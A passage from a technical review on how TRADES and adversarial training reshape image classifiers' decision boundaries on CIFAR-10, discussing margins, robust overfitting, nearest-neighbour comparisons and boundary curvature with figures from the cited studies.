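For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used a much wider network, WRN-34-10. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.29% with standard training, 88.64% with TRADES at β = 1 and 84.92% with TRADES at β = 6. Under a 20-step attack, the TRADES networks had robust accuracies of 49.14% at β = 1 and 56.61% at β = 6. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered these robust accuracies by less than 0.25 percentage points.

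Between 10% and 20% of CIFAR-10's test images get a different label from the TRADES network with β = 6 than from the standard network. Of the 10,000 test images, the standard network gets 471 wrong and the TRADES network gets 1,508 wrong, so at least 1,508 − 471 = 1,037 images are right under standard training and wrong under TRADES. The two networks can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at most 471 + 1,508 = 1,979 labels differ.

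Random variation between training runs cannot explain this, because two standard networks with 471 errors each can disagree on at most 942 images, fewer than the minimum of 1,037 here.

Not every penalty near the training images has this effect. Zhang and colleagues also implemented an older method that compares the network's output on an image with its output on a copy with random noise added. The resulting network had 94.64% clean accuracy and 0.15% robust accuracy. Another older method, which penalises the slope of the loss, gave 95.34% and 0%. Neither made the network robust, so they may have moved the boundary very little anywhere. TRADES searches the ball around each image for the worst perturbation, whereas random noise in thousands of dimensions rarely points in a direction that changes the output much.

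### Test images inside the covered region

The changed labels show that the boundary moved outside the ε-balls around the training images only if the test images lie outside those balls. A test image inside a training image's ε-ball would nearly duplicate that image, and CIFAR-10 does contain some near-duplicates.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for CIFAR-10 test images that have duplicates in the training set. They trained a small network, used its internal features to find the most similar training image for each test image, and inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found duplicates for 286 of the 10,000 test images. None was an exact duplicate, which they define as a pair with almost all pixels approximately identical. Most duplicates came from the same camera shot but were processed differently, for example by a shift or a change of colour. *Do CIFAR-10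 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) uses a looser criterion, the same object in the same pose, and reports about 800.

Two images within 8/255 of each other look the same to a person, so both duplicate counts should include such pairs, although neither measures the largest pixel difference within a pair. Most duplicates are probably not that close, since shifting a picture by one pixel can change many values by more than 8/255. Many training runs also shift and mirror the training images at random, which adds balls around the altered copies. The duplicate counts should include most test images inside those balls too.

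Even if all 800 near-duplicates lie in the covered region and TRADES changed the label of every one, at least 237 other test images must also have changed label. If there are only 286 near-duplicates, as Barz and Denzler counted, the minimum is 751.

The true number is probably close to the full 1,037. Yang and colleagues found that every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220, or seven times ε, from any training image of another class. A test image inside a training ball therefore has the same true label as the training image at the ball's centre. If the TRADES network labels that training image correctly and assigns the same label throughout the ball, it also labels the test image correctly. New errors are therefore least likely inside the training balls, so the boundary must have moved across natural images outside them.

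Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations of test images to attack a standard network, then applied them to a TRADES network with β = 1. The TRADES network's accuracy was 87.60%, about one point below its accuracy on clean images. Perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy to 70.14%. Thus, most perturbations that fool the standard network on unseen images do not fool the TRADES network, whose boundary near those images is more like that of the adversarially trained network.

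### Training images that robust networks leave unfitted

Some of the lost accuracy may come from training images that the network no longer fits. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argue in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that robust training stops fitting two kinds of image: mislabelled ones, and correctly labelled ones that look unlike the rest of their class. Standard training memorises both. Memorising an unusual cat helps the network classify similar cats in the test set, so failing to fit it can lower clean accuracy. TRADES's robustness penalty does little to prevent this, because it is close to zero when the network makes the same wrong prediction for an image and its perturbed copies.

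Sanyal and colleagues illustrated how this moves the boundary with a two-dimensional experiment, in which they spread the data over separate discs of different sizes, each with a single label. Standard training labelled every disc correctly but left very small margins around many of them. Adversarial training removed the boundary around the smallest discs, so every input in those neighbourhoods got the other label, and left larger margins around the remaining discs.

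They then tested the idea on image datasets. On MNIST, they gave 15% of the training images random labels. A standard network fitted all the training labels, while an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, of which 994 had random labels. But if the random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits, about 8,100 of the 60,000 training images had a wrong label, and the adversarially trained network still fitted roughly seven in eight of those wrong labels.

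Sanyal and colleagues identified rare images by their self-influence, which is how much less likely a network is to classify an image correctly if that image was missing from its training set. Self-influence is high for images that resemble little else in the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the training images that an adversarially trained network got wrong had higher self-influence than is typical for their class. Sanyal and colleagues also show pairs of very similar training and test images where the robust network got both wrong and a standard network got both right. Some of these pairs come from a TRADES network on MNIST. Because the pairs were chosen by hand, they show that the effect exists but not how much it lowers accuracy.

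Clean accuracy on the training images gives a better idea of the amount. Sanyal and colleagues report these figures for a ResNet-50 with ℓ2 adversarial training:

| Clean accuracy | Standard training | ε = 0.25 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 99.98% | 97.23% | 86.03% |
| Test images | 95.25% | 92.77% | 81.62% |

Accuracy falls by about the same amount in both rows, as expected if the network makes new test errors because it no longer fits some training images. But in Yang and colleagues' experiments, a TRADES network with β = 6 scored 9.35 points lower on the test images than a network with standard training, even though it classified 98.93% of the clean training images correctly. It misclassified only about 1% of them, so the failure to fit those images can hardly explain most of the loss.

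Sanyal and colleagues also prove that fitting mislabelled images can make robustness impossible. Suppose the inputs fall into a limited number of clusters, each with one true class and no wider than ε. With enough training data, every cluster contains at least one mislabelled image. A classifier that fits this image mislabels a point within ε of every input in the cluster, so an attacker can always move the input to a misclassified point.

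CIFAR-10 has no such clusters at the usual ε. A cluster would contain training images with different labels less than 0.031 apart, but the smallest distance Yang and colleagues found between such images was 0.212. A network could therefore fit the mislabelled images and still keep its prediction constant in every training ball. If it doesn't fit them, the reason must be how it learns. In one of Sanyal and colleagues' toy problems, the network took longer to fit mislabelled images than correctly labelled ones, so stopping training early can be enough to leave them unfitted.

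Smaller differences between a network's logits may also explain the lost accuracy, without reference to particular training images. In *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and Jia (2020) adversarially trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with three perturbation sizes. For each test image, they subtracted the highest other logit from the logit of the correct class. With larger training perturbations, these differences clustered more closely around zero and clean accuracy fell.

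Wen and colleagues trace this to the weights. Each layer stretches some directions of its input more than others, and stronger adversarial training made the stretching more even. The network then responds less to small perturbations and to the differences between classes, so more images end up slightly on the wrong side of the boundary. Because the layers process every input, this effect may extend beyond the ball around a training image. Wen and colleagues describe the test images as concentrating around the decision boundary, but a small difference between logits does not necessarily mean that an image is close to the boundary. If the logits and their slopes shrink by the same factor, the distance stays the same.

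### Robust overfitting

The evidence so far suggests that robustness training changes the decision boundary far from the training data, but long training runs also show an effect local to the training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained robust networks for much longer than usual. The robust error on the training images kept falling, while the robust error on the test images fell at first and then rose. They call this robust overfitting. In standard training, longer training usually does not harm performance on test images.

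The table compares the end of training with the point where robust test error was lowest, for wide networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

| Method | Robust test error, lowest | Robust test error, end | Clean test error, at lowest robust error | Clean test error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% | 15.9% | 15.0% |

Late training with TRADES made the network vulnerable at another 5.6% of the test images. One would expect this if training were making the network robust in small regions around the training images and less robust around others. The gap between training and test images can become very large, as it did in Yang and colleagues' network with β = 6.

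The timing also helps separate the local effect from the wider one. At its best point, the TRADES network was robust on 55% of the test images, so much of the boundary around unseen photographs had already moved before robust overfitting set in. The clean error was already 15.9% by then and fell by about one percentage point afterwards, so robust overfitting does not cause the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Fitting the training images more closely also recovers little of that loss, which is a further reason to doubt that unfitted images account for most of it.

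Rice and colleagues saw robust overfitting in three of four TRADES set-ups with ℓ∞ balls. The exception used a smaller network and a short training schedule. A run with ℓ2 balls had a different problem, with clean error rising from 15.7% to 33.9% by the end. Rice and colleagues used their own attack settings for this run because Zhang and colleagues had not published any for ℓ2 balls, so the result may be weak evidence about TRADES in general.

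The usual remedy is early stopping, which means using the version of the network saved when its robust error on held-out images was lowest. Rice and colleagues checked that this works without using the test set to choose the stopping point. When they chose it using 1,000 training images held out for validation, a ResNet-18 reached a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they chose it using the test set.

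Early stopping also removed most of the difference in robust error between adversarial training and TRADES. Using the same attack as Zhang and colleagues, Rice and colleagues measured a robust error of 42.3% for adversarial training, slightly lower than the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues reported for TRADES. Because the two methods perform similarly overall on unseen images, measurements of one are more useful as evidence about the other, although the methods can put the boundary in different places.

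### A comparison with nearest neighbours

Robustness at the training images can imply little about other images, as the nearest-neighbour classifier shows. It gives every input the label of the closest training image in the ℓ2 norm, so its boundary runs midway between training images of different classes. If the closest such pair is a distance d apart, every training image is robust to ℓ2 changes smaller than d/2, without any robust training.

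In *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, Hagai and Weiss (2024) compared the 1-nearest-neighbor classifier with TRADES on 45 two-class problems, one for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. They tested ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 and ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.74. All figures in the table are averages over the 45 problems.

| Classifier | Clean, test | ℓ∞ robust, training | ℓ∞ robust, test | ℓ2 robust, training | ℓ2 robust, test |
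|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 75.11% | 100% | 58.76% | 100% | 52.96% |
| TRADES, recommended settings | 95.24% | 61.60% | 58.51% | 14.36% | 14.07% |
| TRADES, tuned for each problem | 92.71% | 74.64% | 73.36% | 29.31% | 27.87% |
| TRADES with both kinds of ball | 94.36% | 77.20% | 72.58% | 29.64% | 28.62% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier is correct throughout the ball of every training image, yet its ℓ∞ robust accuracy is 41 points lower on test images than on training images. With tuned settings, TRADES misclassifies some point in a quarter of the training balls, but its robust accuracy is almost as high on test images as on training images. These TRADES networks show little sign of patches, whereas Yang and colleagues' network has a gap of more than 40 points between training and test images. The effect of TRADES is therefore much more local for some tasks and training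 settings than for others.

These experiments are less useful for comparing TRADES with standard training, because something about the training of the standard networks was unusual. Their clean accuracy was only 86.02%, lower than that of every version of TRADES in the table, although standard training usually gives higher clean accuracy than TRADES. Their ℓ∞ robust accuracy was 32.49%, while other studies find values close to zero for standard training.

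Hagai and Weiss also tested public models from RobustBench, a leaderboard for robust classifiers. They report that one model had a robust accuracy of less than 5% once they "slightly" changed the permitted perturbations, from the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 to an ℓ2 ball large enough to enclose it. The ℓ2 ball had a radius of about 1.74, which is the ℓ2 length of a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 (√3,072 × 8/255).

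An ℓ2 radius of 1.74 is a much larger threat than the word "slightly" suggests, since RobustBench's ℓ2 leaderboard uses a radius of 0.5. It lets an attacker turn one black pixel completely white, because changing the pixel's three colour values from 0 to 1 has a length of √3, or about 1.73. The ℓ2 ball's volume exceeds that of the ℓ∞ ball by a factor with more than 960 digits, so almost none of the ℓ2 ball lies inside the ℓ∞ ball. However, Hagai and Weiss inspected the perturbed images and found them almost indistinguishable from the originals, so a good classifier should still get them right.

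The low accuracy shows that a robust model's boundary can come close to an image once perturbations may leave the ball used in training. A radius of 1.74 is hard for TRADES even when training includes it, so the low accuracy may not be due only to the perturbations being unseen. In the version in the last row of the table, training also covered the larger ℓ2 ball, but the ℓ2 robust accuracy was still below 30%, even on the training images, and barely higher than that of the tuned version, which was trained without that ball.

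Hagai and Weiss then compared the nearest-neighbour classifier with all 69 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard. It was more robust than almost all of them to the larger ℓ2 perturbations and to ℓ∞ perturbations of the training images. So most of these models are not fully robust even on their training images. Hagai and Weiss do not recommend nearest neighbours in pixel space as a practical classifier, because its clean accuracy is far too low.

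### Unlabelled and synthetic images

If the covered region limited the effect of TRADES, adding images should help by enlarging that region. The penalty can use any image, but the clean-accuracy term needs labels, which researchers often produce with a standard classifier, as in robust self-training.

Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images with labels of this kind to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With early stopping, the robust test error of a ResNet-18 fell from 46.7% to 40.2%. No other remedy they tried, including weight decay and two ways of altering the training images, improved on early stopping by nearly as much. Without early stopping, the gain mostly vanished, and the robust error at the end of training averaged 47.1% and fluctuated by several points.

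Synthetic images can make a training set far larger. One of the leading models in Hagai and Weiss's comparison used 50 million of them, a thousand times the number of images in the CIFAR-10 training set. They came from a diffusion model, a type of network that generates new images similar to those in its training data.

Even 50 million balls cover almost none of the input space, because the number needed to cover all of it has thousands of digits. A new photograph will still usually lie outside every ball, so the benefit at test images must come mainly from how the network generalises.

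Separate patches also become less practical as the number of images grows. Li and Li count about 154 million parameters for patches around 50,000 images, which a wide image network can approach, but about 154 billion for patches around 50 million images. There may be ways to memorise the balls with fewer parameters, so this does not rule patches out, but it makes a solution that treats similar images alike comparatively easier to fit.

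The benchmark results are consistent with this. According to Hagai and Weiss, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2024 was above 60% for models trained on CIFAR-10 alone and above 70% for models trained with additional data. The wide TRADES network of 2019 reached about 56% with almost the same ε.

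## How far and in what shape the boundary moves around images

Comparing labels at test images shows which images the boundary has crossed. It doesn't show how far the boundary moved around images whose labels stayed the same, or whether its shape changed. Answering those questions requires measuring distance and curvature.

### Measuring distance in thousands of dimensions

The distance from an image to the boundary depends heavily on direction. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance R from an image with d pixel values. A random direction is nearly parallel to the boundary, so a straight path that way, if it reaches the boundary at all, is typically about √d × R long. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. Random directions therefore greatly overestimate the margin, which is the shortest distance to the boundary, so researchers use attacks to search for the shortest path.

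An attack can only give an upper bound on the margin. If it finds an input with a different label at distance r, the label must switch somewhere on the straight path to that input, so the boundary is at most r away. But the attack may have missed a closer part of the boundary. If the boundary lies 0.3 to the left of an image and 0.5 to the right, an attack that searches only to the right measures 0.5, although the margin is 0.3.

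A lower bound on the distance to the boundary requires a proof that no input within that distance has a different label. One way to prove this is to bound how fast the logits can change. If the gap between the two highest logits is z and cannot shrink by more than L per unit of distance, the boundary is at least z/L away. L has to hold throughout the neighbourhood, and *MMA Training* (2018), which proposes a method for enlarging margins directly, notes that controlling L only at the data points is often not accurate around them.

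Many searches for the nearest boundary point approximate the boundary as flat. They compute the gradients of the logits at the current point, work out where the boundary would be if those gradients stayed constant, move there and repeat. DeepFool and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) both work this way, but FAB also pulls each new point back towards the original image.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, describe a way to check such searches, based on the fact that the shortest ℓ2 path from an image must meet the boundary at a right angle. They report that FAB finds good boundary points for over 90% of correctly classified images, but they count a point as good even when the path to it is up to about 37 degrees away from a right angle. A point that passes this check may also be the nearest only in its own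 neighbourhood, with the boundary closer in another direction.

Attacks give only upper bounds on the margin, so the measured difference between two networks' margins can be too large or too small. If an attack misses nearby boundary points more often on a robust network than on a standard one, the measured increase in margin is too large. Small differences between networks are therefore less reliable than large ones that several methods reproduce.

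### Margins beyond the training radius

The TRADES penalty evaluates the classifier only up to distance ε from each training image. Xu and colleagues trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, tuned each method for robustness at 8/255, and attacked the test images at smaller and larger distances using AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The table shows some of their results.

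| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust at 4/255 | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 64.64% | 38.16% | 7.55% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

For about a fifth of all test images, the attacks found no boundary of the TRADES network within 16/255. About 40% of the images with a margin above 8/255 also have a margin above 16/255, compared with 30% for adversarial training. The boundary around many unseen images has therefore moved well past the distance at which the penalty operates. TRADES also has the lowest clean accuracy in the table.

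Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, argue that these two facts are connected. They found that adversarial training increases a deep network's margin more than necessary along certain adversarial directions. If the boundary moves too far from one class, it reaches natural images of the next class and the network mislabels them.

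They tested this explanation by intervening. Their method, Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), adds extra examples with deliberately wrong labels. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) classes HAT as a variation of TRADES and gives the formula for the extra example. If x is a training image and x′ is the worst perturbation found in its ε-ball, the helper example is

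x + 2(x′ − x)

The helper example lies in the same direction from the clean image as the adversarial example x′, but twice as far away. It is given a wrong label, supplied by a network pre-trained only on clean images, and it adds a third term to the loss. The ordinary TRADES terms train the classifier to keep the same label up to x′, while the new term trains it to give a different label at twice that distance. Together they favour a boundary somewhere between the two points.

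Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that HAT, which keeps the TRADES objective and adds a term to counter wide margins, notably improves clean accuracy without reducing robustness. This is better evidence that wide margins lower accuracy than a correlation between the two, because HAT targets the suspected cause.

The intervention doesn't completely isolate the effect of the margin, however. The labels come from a standard network, so they also give the robust network some information about where the standard boundary is. In experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues, robust self-training recovered clean accuracy without helper examples, by training the robust network to agree with a standard one. Some of HAT's benefit could come from the same kind of agreement.

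HAT also changes the locality argument because its loss can evaluate the classifier outside the ball around x that TRADES covers. If x′ is at the edge of that ball, the helper example lies at distance 2ε from x, and a training term directly affects the boundary there.

An "excessive" margin here is wider than robustness at ε requires, but not necessarily wider than a perfect classifier's. Yang and colleagues measured the two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels, and the point halfway between them is 0.106 from each. A helper example at 16/255, or about 0.063, is closer than that, so a classifier that assigned each point to the nearest possible class would keep the original label there. A perfect classifier could have margins wider than 16/255 without losing accuracy on these images, but actual networks lose accuracy because of how they learn.

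### Remedies that reshape the margin

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, also attribute the poor trade-off to a large and unnecessary increase in margin along adversarial directions. They argue that this increase makes natural and adversarial examples cross over heavily, and they propose training for a moderate margin instead.

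Existing remedies for robust overfitting, such as early stopping and weight perturbation, tend to reduce clean accuracy more than plain adversarial training does. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser (2022) found that adding helper examples to these remedies raised clean accuracy without compromising robust accuracy, and required little extra computation. The benefit of helper examples is therefore not limited to one training method.

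The methods in the table above adjust margins in different ways. MMA trains on the closest boundary point it can find for each image, so the perturbation size varies by image. GAIRAT gives more weight to images whose label an attack can flip in few steps. GAIRAT has the highest clean accuracy in the table, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 16 points below that of TRADES.

Xu and colleagues designed DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training), which computes an approximate margin for each correctly classified training image and penalises small margins more than large ones. On CIFAR-10, the penalty stops at a margin of 16/255, so widening a margin beyond that does not reduce it further. DyART's clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher than that of TRADES, and its robust accuracy is slightly higher at 8/255 but 0.8 points lower at 16/255.

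That comparison complicates the excess-margin explanation, because wide margins alone do not determine clean accuracy. DyART keeps nearly all of the wide margins of TRADES but recovers much of the difference in clean accuracy. MMA has much smaller margins than TRADES but hardly any more clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, DyART beats TRADES in both clean accuracy (49.71% against 46.68%) and robust accuracy at 16/255 (5.65% against 4.43%). The comparison is consistent with Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's more specific claim that the margin is too wide in certain directions, because robust accuracy at a given radius depends only on the shortest distance to the boundary, not its direction.

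### Directions that training perturbations hardly touch

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured margins in different directions. They used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies that carry broad shapes to high frequencies that carry fine texture. Within each of a series of frequency bands, they used DeepFool to look for the smallest ℓ2 change that flips the classifier's label for a test image.

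For standard networks on MNIST and ImageNet, the margin was small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10 it was roughly the same across the spectrum. A further experiment tested whether the data or the architecture causes this pattern by swapping the low and high frequencies in every image and training again. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins largely swapped too, so the pattern depends on where the data carry information about the class.

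The next experiment used adversarial training with ℓ2 balls, so it does not test TRADES itself. Margins rose everywhere, but on all three datasets they rose most at high frequencies. This happened on ImageNet even though the standard network's margin at high frequencies was already much larger than the training perturbations. No permitted perturbation in those directions could have reached the boundary.

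Proportional growth could explain part of this, since doubling every margin would add the most where the margin was already largest. But proportional growth can't explain the result on CIFAR-10, where the standard margins were roughly equal. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also recorded the perturbations that adversarial training produced on CIFAR-10. Nearly all of the perturbations' energy was at low frequencies, so the margin grew most in directions roughly perpendicular to the perturbations.

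They explain this by suggesting that the perturbations mask some features during training, so the network stops using them, and an image can then move far along those features before its classification changes. A separate experiment supports the idea that a network becomes insensitive to features missing from its training data. They removed the high frequencies from every CIFAR-10 training image and continued training a standard network on the filtered images for a few epochs. The network lost its boundaries at high frequencies. Training on filtered images from scratch had the same effect and lowered accuracy on the original test images by only about three points. A network trained on the original images classified only 27.45% of the filtered ones correctly.

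Melamed and colleagues' prediction that standard training leaves a network sensitive to changes that no training image contains does not transfer directly to these networks. The filtered images contain no high frequencies, yet the networks trained on them became insensitive to high frequencies. Convolutional layers may account for the difference, because a small filter responds to several frequencies at once and learning at low frequencies can change its response at high ones. Weight decay could have a similar effect.

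#### A small shift with a large effect

The mechanism is easier to follow in an artificial dataset where each input has 100 coordinates, 98 of which are noise. The first coordinate is +a for the positive class and −a for the negative class. Along the second coordinate, the two classes alternate every 10 units. A network can separate the classes either with one flat boundary across the first coordinate or by switching its prediction many times along the second.

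Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ran standard training for several values of a. When a was below 0.2, the network barely used the first coordinate and switched its label back and forth along the second. When a exceeded 0.5, the network abruptly changed to the single flat boundary. Test accuracy was 100% in every case, and other random seeds gave the same result.

Raising a from 0.1 to 0.6 moves each training point by half a unit, and the switches along the second coordinate, about 5 units from the training points on either side, disappear. So a small shift in the training points can change a network's boundary at a distance ten times the size of the shift. The experiment moves the points once and does not search for worst-case perturbations, so it illustrates how robust training could have distant effects but does not measure them.

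Another of their experiments suggests a more local effect. They took a ResNet-18 with 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and replaced 100 random training images with correctly labeled adversarial versions. After further training, the boundary was much farther from those 100 images in the direction of the original attack. It changed far less near 1,000 unmodified training images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

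For a small number of perturbed images, the network behaves somewhat as the patch picture predicts. Training on perturbed versions of all 50,000 images is different, because it may be easier for the network to drop a feature altogether than to learn 50,000 exceptions.

### How one training step moves the boundary

All these measurements compare finished networks. Xu and colleagues instead measured how fast the boundary moves around each image during training. Let φ be the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit, so the boundary is where φ = 0. Let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to an image, and let θ′ be the rate at which training changes the parameters. The margin then changes at the speed

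(∇θφ(x̂) · θ′) / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖\*

The numerator is the rate at which training raises φ at the old boundary point. If it is positive, that point gets the correct label after the step, and the boundary has moved outwards. The denominator is the dual norm of the gradient of φ with respect to the pixels. Where φ is nearly flat, a given change in φ moves the boundary further, so the speed is high.

Xu and colleagues applied the formula to two partly trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. One had received standard training and had 85% clean and 0% robust accuracy, while the other had received adversarial training and had 75% clean and 42% robust accuracy. The researchers ran one step of adversarial training with ε = 8/255 on each network and measured the boundary's speed for the correctly classified images in that batch.

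In the first network, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the images with margins below 8/255, and in the second, to 29.4% of them. The step was training on these images, and they were the ones that most needed a wider margin.

Shared parameters may explain this, because every other perturbed image in the batch also changes φ at x̂, and these changes can outweigh the effect of the image's own perturbation. If each image's update changed φ only inside that image's ball, training on one image could not reduce another's margin.

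A second possible cause of shrinking margins does not involve other images. The attack in adversarial training looks for the point with the highest loss, which may not be the nearest boundary point. A training step can therefore improve the output at the highest-loss point while worsening it at the nearest boundary point, even though both are in the same ball. DyART largely avoids this problem because it acts close to the nearest boundary point. In the standard network, it reduced the share of shrinking margins from 29.2% to 15.3% among images with margins below 4/255. Interaction between images is the most likely reason that the remaining margins shrank, although DyART's approximate boundary points may also contribute.

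Each measurement covers one training step on one batch, so it does not show that any image ends training with a smaller margin than it started with. Most of the vulnerable images gained margin, and over a full run the gains outweigh the losses, because robust accuracy rises. Xu and colleagues used TRADES only in the accuracy comparison, so the 29% figure applies to adversarial training. Images also share parameters under TRADES, but the opposing terms in its loss could make the figure larger or smaller.

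### Distances in fifty directions

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of boundary geometry. It compares a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, using 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that both networks classify correctly. The training radius was 0.5, and all distances are in the ℓ2 norm.

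For each image, the researchers searched for the shortest change that flips the predicted label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They then repeated the search for up to 50 directions, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the previous ones. Each search depends on the directions already found, so the distances are upper bounds, and different early directions might give shorter distances later.

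Each entry in the paper's table of accuracies at different distances is a network's clean accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 images that keep their label at that distance. Dividing an entry by clean accuracy gives the share of images whose boundary is farther away than that distance.

| Distance | Standard, 1st direction | Robust, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Robust, 10th direction |
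|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

In the first direction, which approximates the overall margin, the median distance to the boundary is between 0.1 and 0.25 for the standard network and between 0.5 and 1 for the robust one, so it at least doubles. The robust network's boundary is more than 1 away, or twice the training radius, for 40 of the 100 images in the first direction and 81 in the tenth. None of the 100 images were in the training set.

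Paiton and colleagues write in their abstract that distances and curvatures "reduce" near images after adversarial training, but they write in the body of the paper that distances increase, which their numbers support. Adversarial training does reduce the ratio of the largest distance found anywhere in the space spanned by the directions to the largest distance along the directions themselves. The robust network's boundary is farther from the images, but its distance varies less from one direction to the next.

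To measure that ratio, they located the boundary along 100 random combinations of the directions. They kept only boundary points with valid pixel values, which left at least 40% of the combinations for the standard network and at least 60% for the robust one. Discarding the other points leaves out the longest distances and affects the two networks unequally, so the ratio is less reliable than the counts in the table.

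In both networks, the distance to the boundary grows smoothly and slowly as the number of directions increases. The boundary is therefore close to an image in many directions, and adversarial examples do not lie in isolated pockets. Adversarial training moves a broad stretch of the boundary farther from each image.

A second pair of networks, with the larger WideResNet-70-16 architecture, gave similar results. Results differed much more between standard and adversarial training than between architectures. The CIFAR-10 comparison uses only one random seed per network. On MNIST, however, Paiton and colleagues trained five networks of each kind, and distances varied less between seeds than between images. In one MNIST pair, the standard network kept its label at distance 2 for about 2% of 500 test images, compared with about 70% for the adversarially trained network. Paiton and colleagues describe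 all their robust networks as adversarially trained and do not mention the TRADES loss for any of them.

### Flatter boundaries

Curvature describes how fast a surface bends. Let F be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of one other class, so that the boundary between the two is where F = 0. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to the pixels, and let u be a direction of length 1 along the boundary. The curvature in that direction is, up to its sign,

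uᵀHu / ‖∇F‖

A sphere of radius r has curvature 1/r in every direction, and a flat surface has curvature 0. The decision boundary of a CIFAR-10 network has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of 3,071 mutually perpendicular directions along the boundary. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant doesn't change the curvature, because it multiplies the Hessian H and the gradient ∇F by that constant too.

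The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at sharp creases. The network's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the formula would miss the bends. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained both networks with ELU units, a smooth alternative, and the change had little effect on accuracy.

They derive the curvatures by a longer method, writing the boundary as the graph of a function, and report that earlier formulas fail on a sphere. The errors they list for one of these formulas, by Poole and others, equal 1/(rn) for a sphere of radius r in n dimensions. Counting an extra zero curvature for the direction perpendicular to the sphere produces the same error, so the formula is correct along the surface. Their printed derivation gives one mixed second derivative the wrong index. Those derivatives are zero on a sphere, so testing on a sphere could not have revealed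 the mistake. The mistake has no effect if the last axis is perpendicular to the boundary, and it may be only a misprint.

Adversarial training made the boundary flatter both near test images and between pairs of them, and by a larger amount near the images. The curvature measurements covered 50 test images. Near an image, they were taken at the boundary points that the search for adversarial examples found.

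We can learn more about distant effects from the boundary between two test images. On CIFAR-10, training images of different classes are at least about 3.5 apart in the ℓ2 norm, since Hagai and Weiss's nearest-neighbour classifier resisted every change of length 1.74 to a training image. If two test images are that far apart, balls of radius 0.5 around them cover less than a third of the line between them. A flatter boundary on such lines suggests that adversarial training changed the boundary's shape between the classes as well as around individual images.

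The larger margins alone don't explain the flattening. If the nearest boundary point is at distance R, the boundary cannot wrap around the image more tightly than a sphere of radius R, so its curvature towards the image is at most 1/R. This limit falls from 10 to 1 as R grows from 0.1 to 1. But it doesn't apply when the boundary bends away from the image, as the standard network's boundary near images tended to do on average.

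Robust training makes the logits change more slowly, but this doesn't explain the lower curvature either. Curvature has the slope ‖∇F‖ in its denominator, so a smaller slope would raise the curvature if the second derivatives H stayed the same. If the slope fell at the boundary too, the second derivatives must have fallen by an even larger factor.

The flattening also depends on direction. The standard and robust networks differed less within random subspaces than within subspaces spanned by adversarial directions. Paiton and colleagues repeated the curvature measurements on the larger architecture, using ten images and eight directions each, and got largely consistent results.

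### Whether a robust boundary is simpler

Flatter boundaries are consistent with the theory for known distributions, in which minimising robust error shortens the boundary and removes detail finer than ε. But Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, conclude that robust models learn more complex boundaries than standard ones. The paper examines how neighbouring data points of different classes are arranged, and how complex a boundary must be to separate them when every point must keep its label under perturbation.

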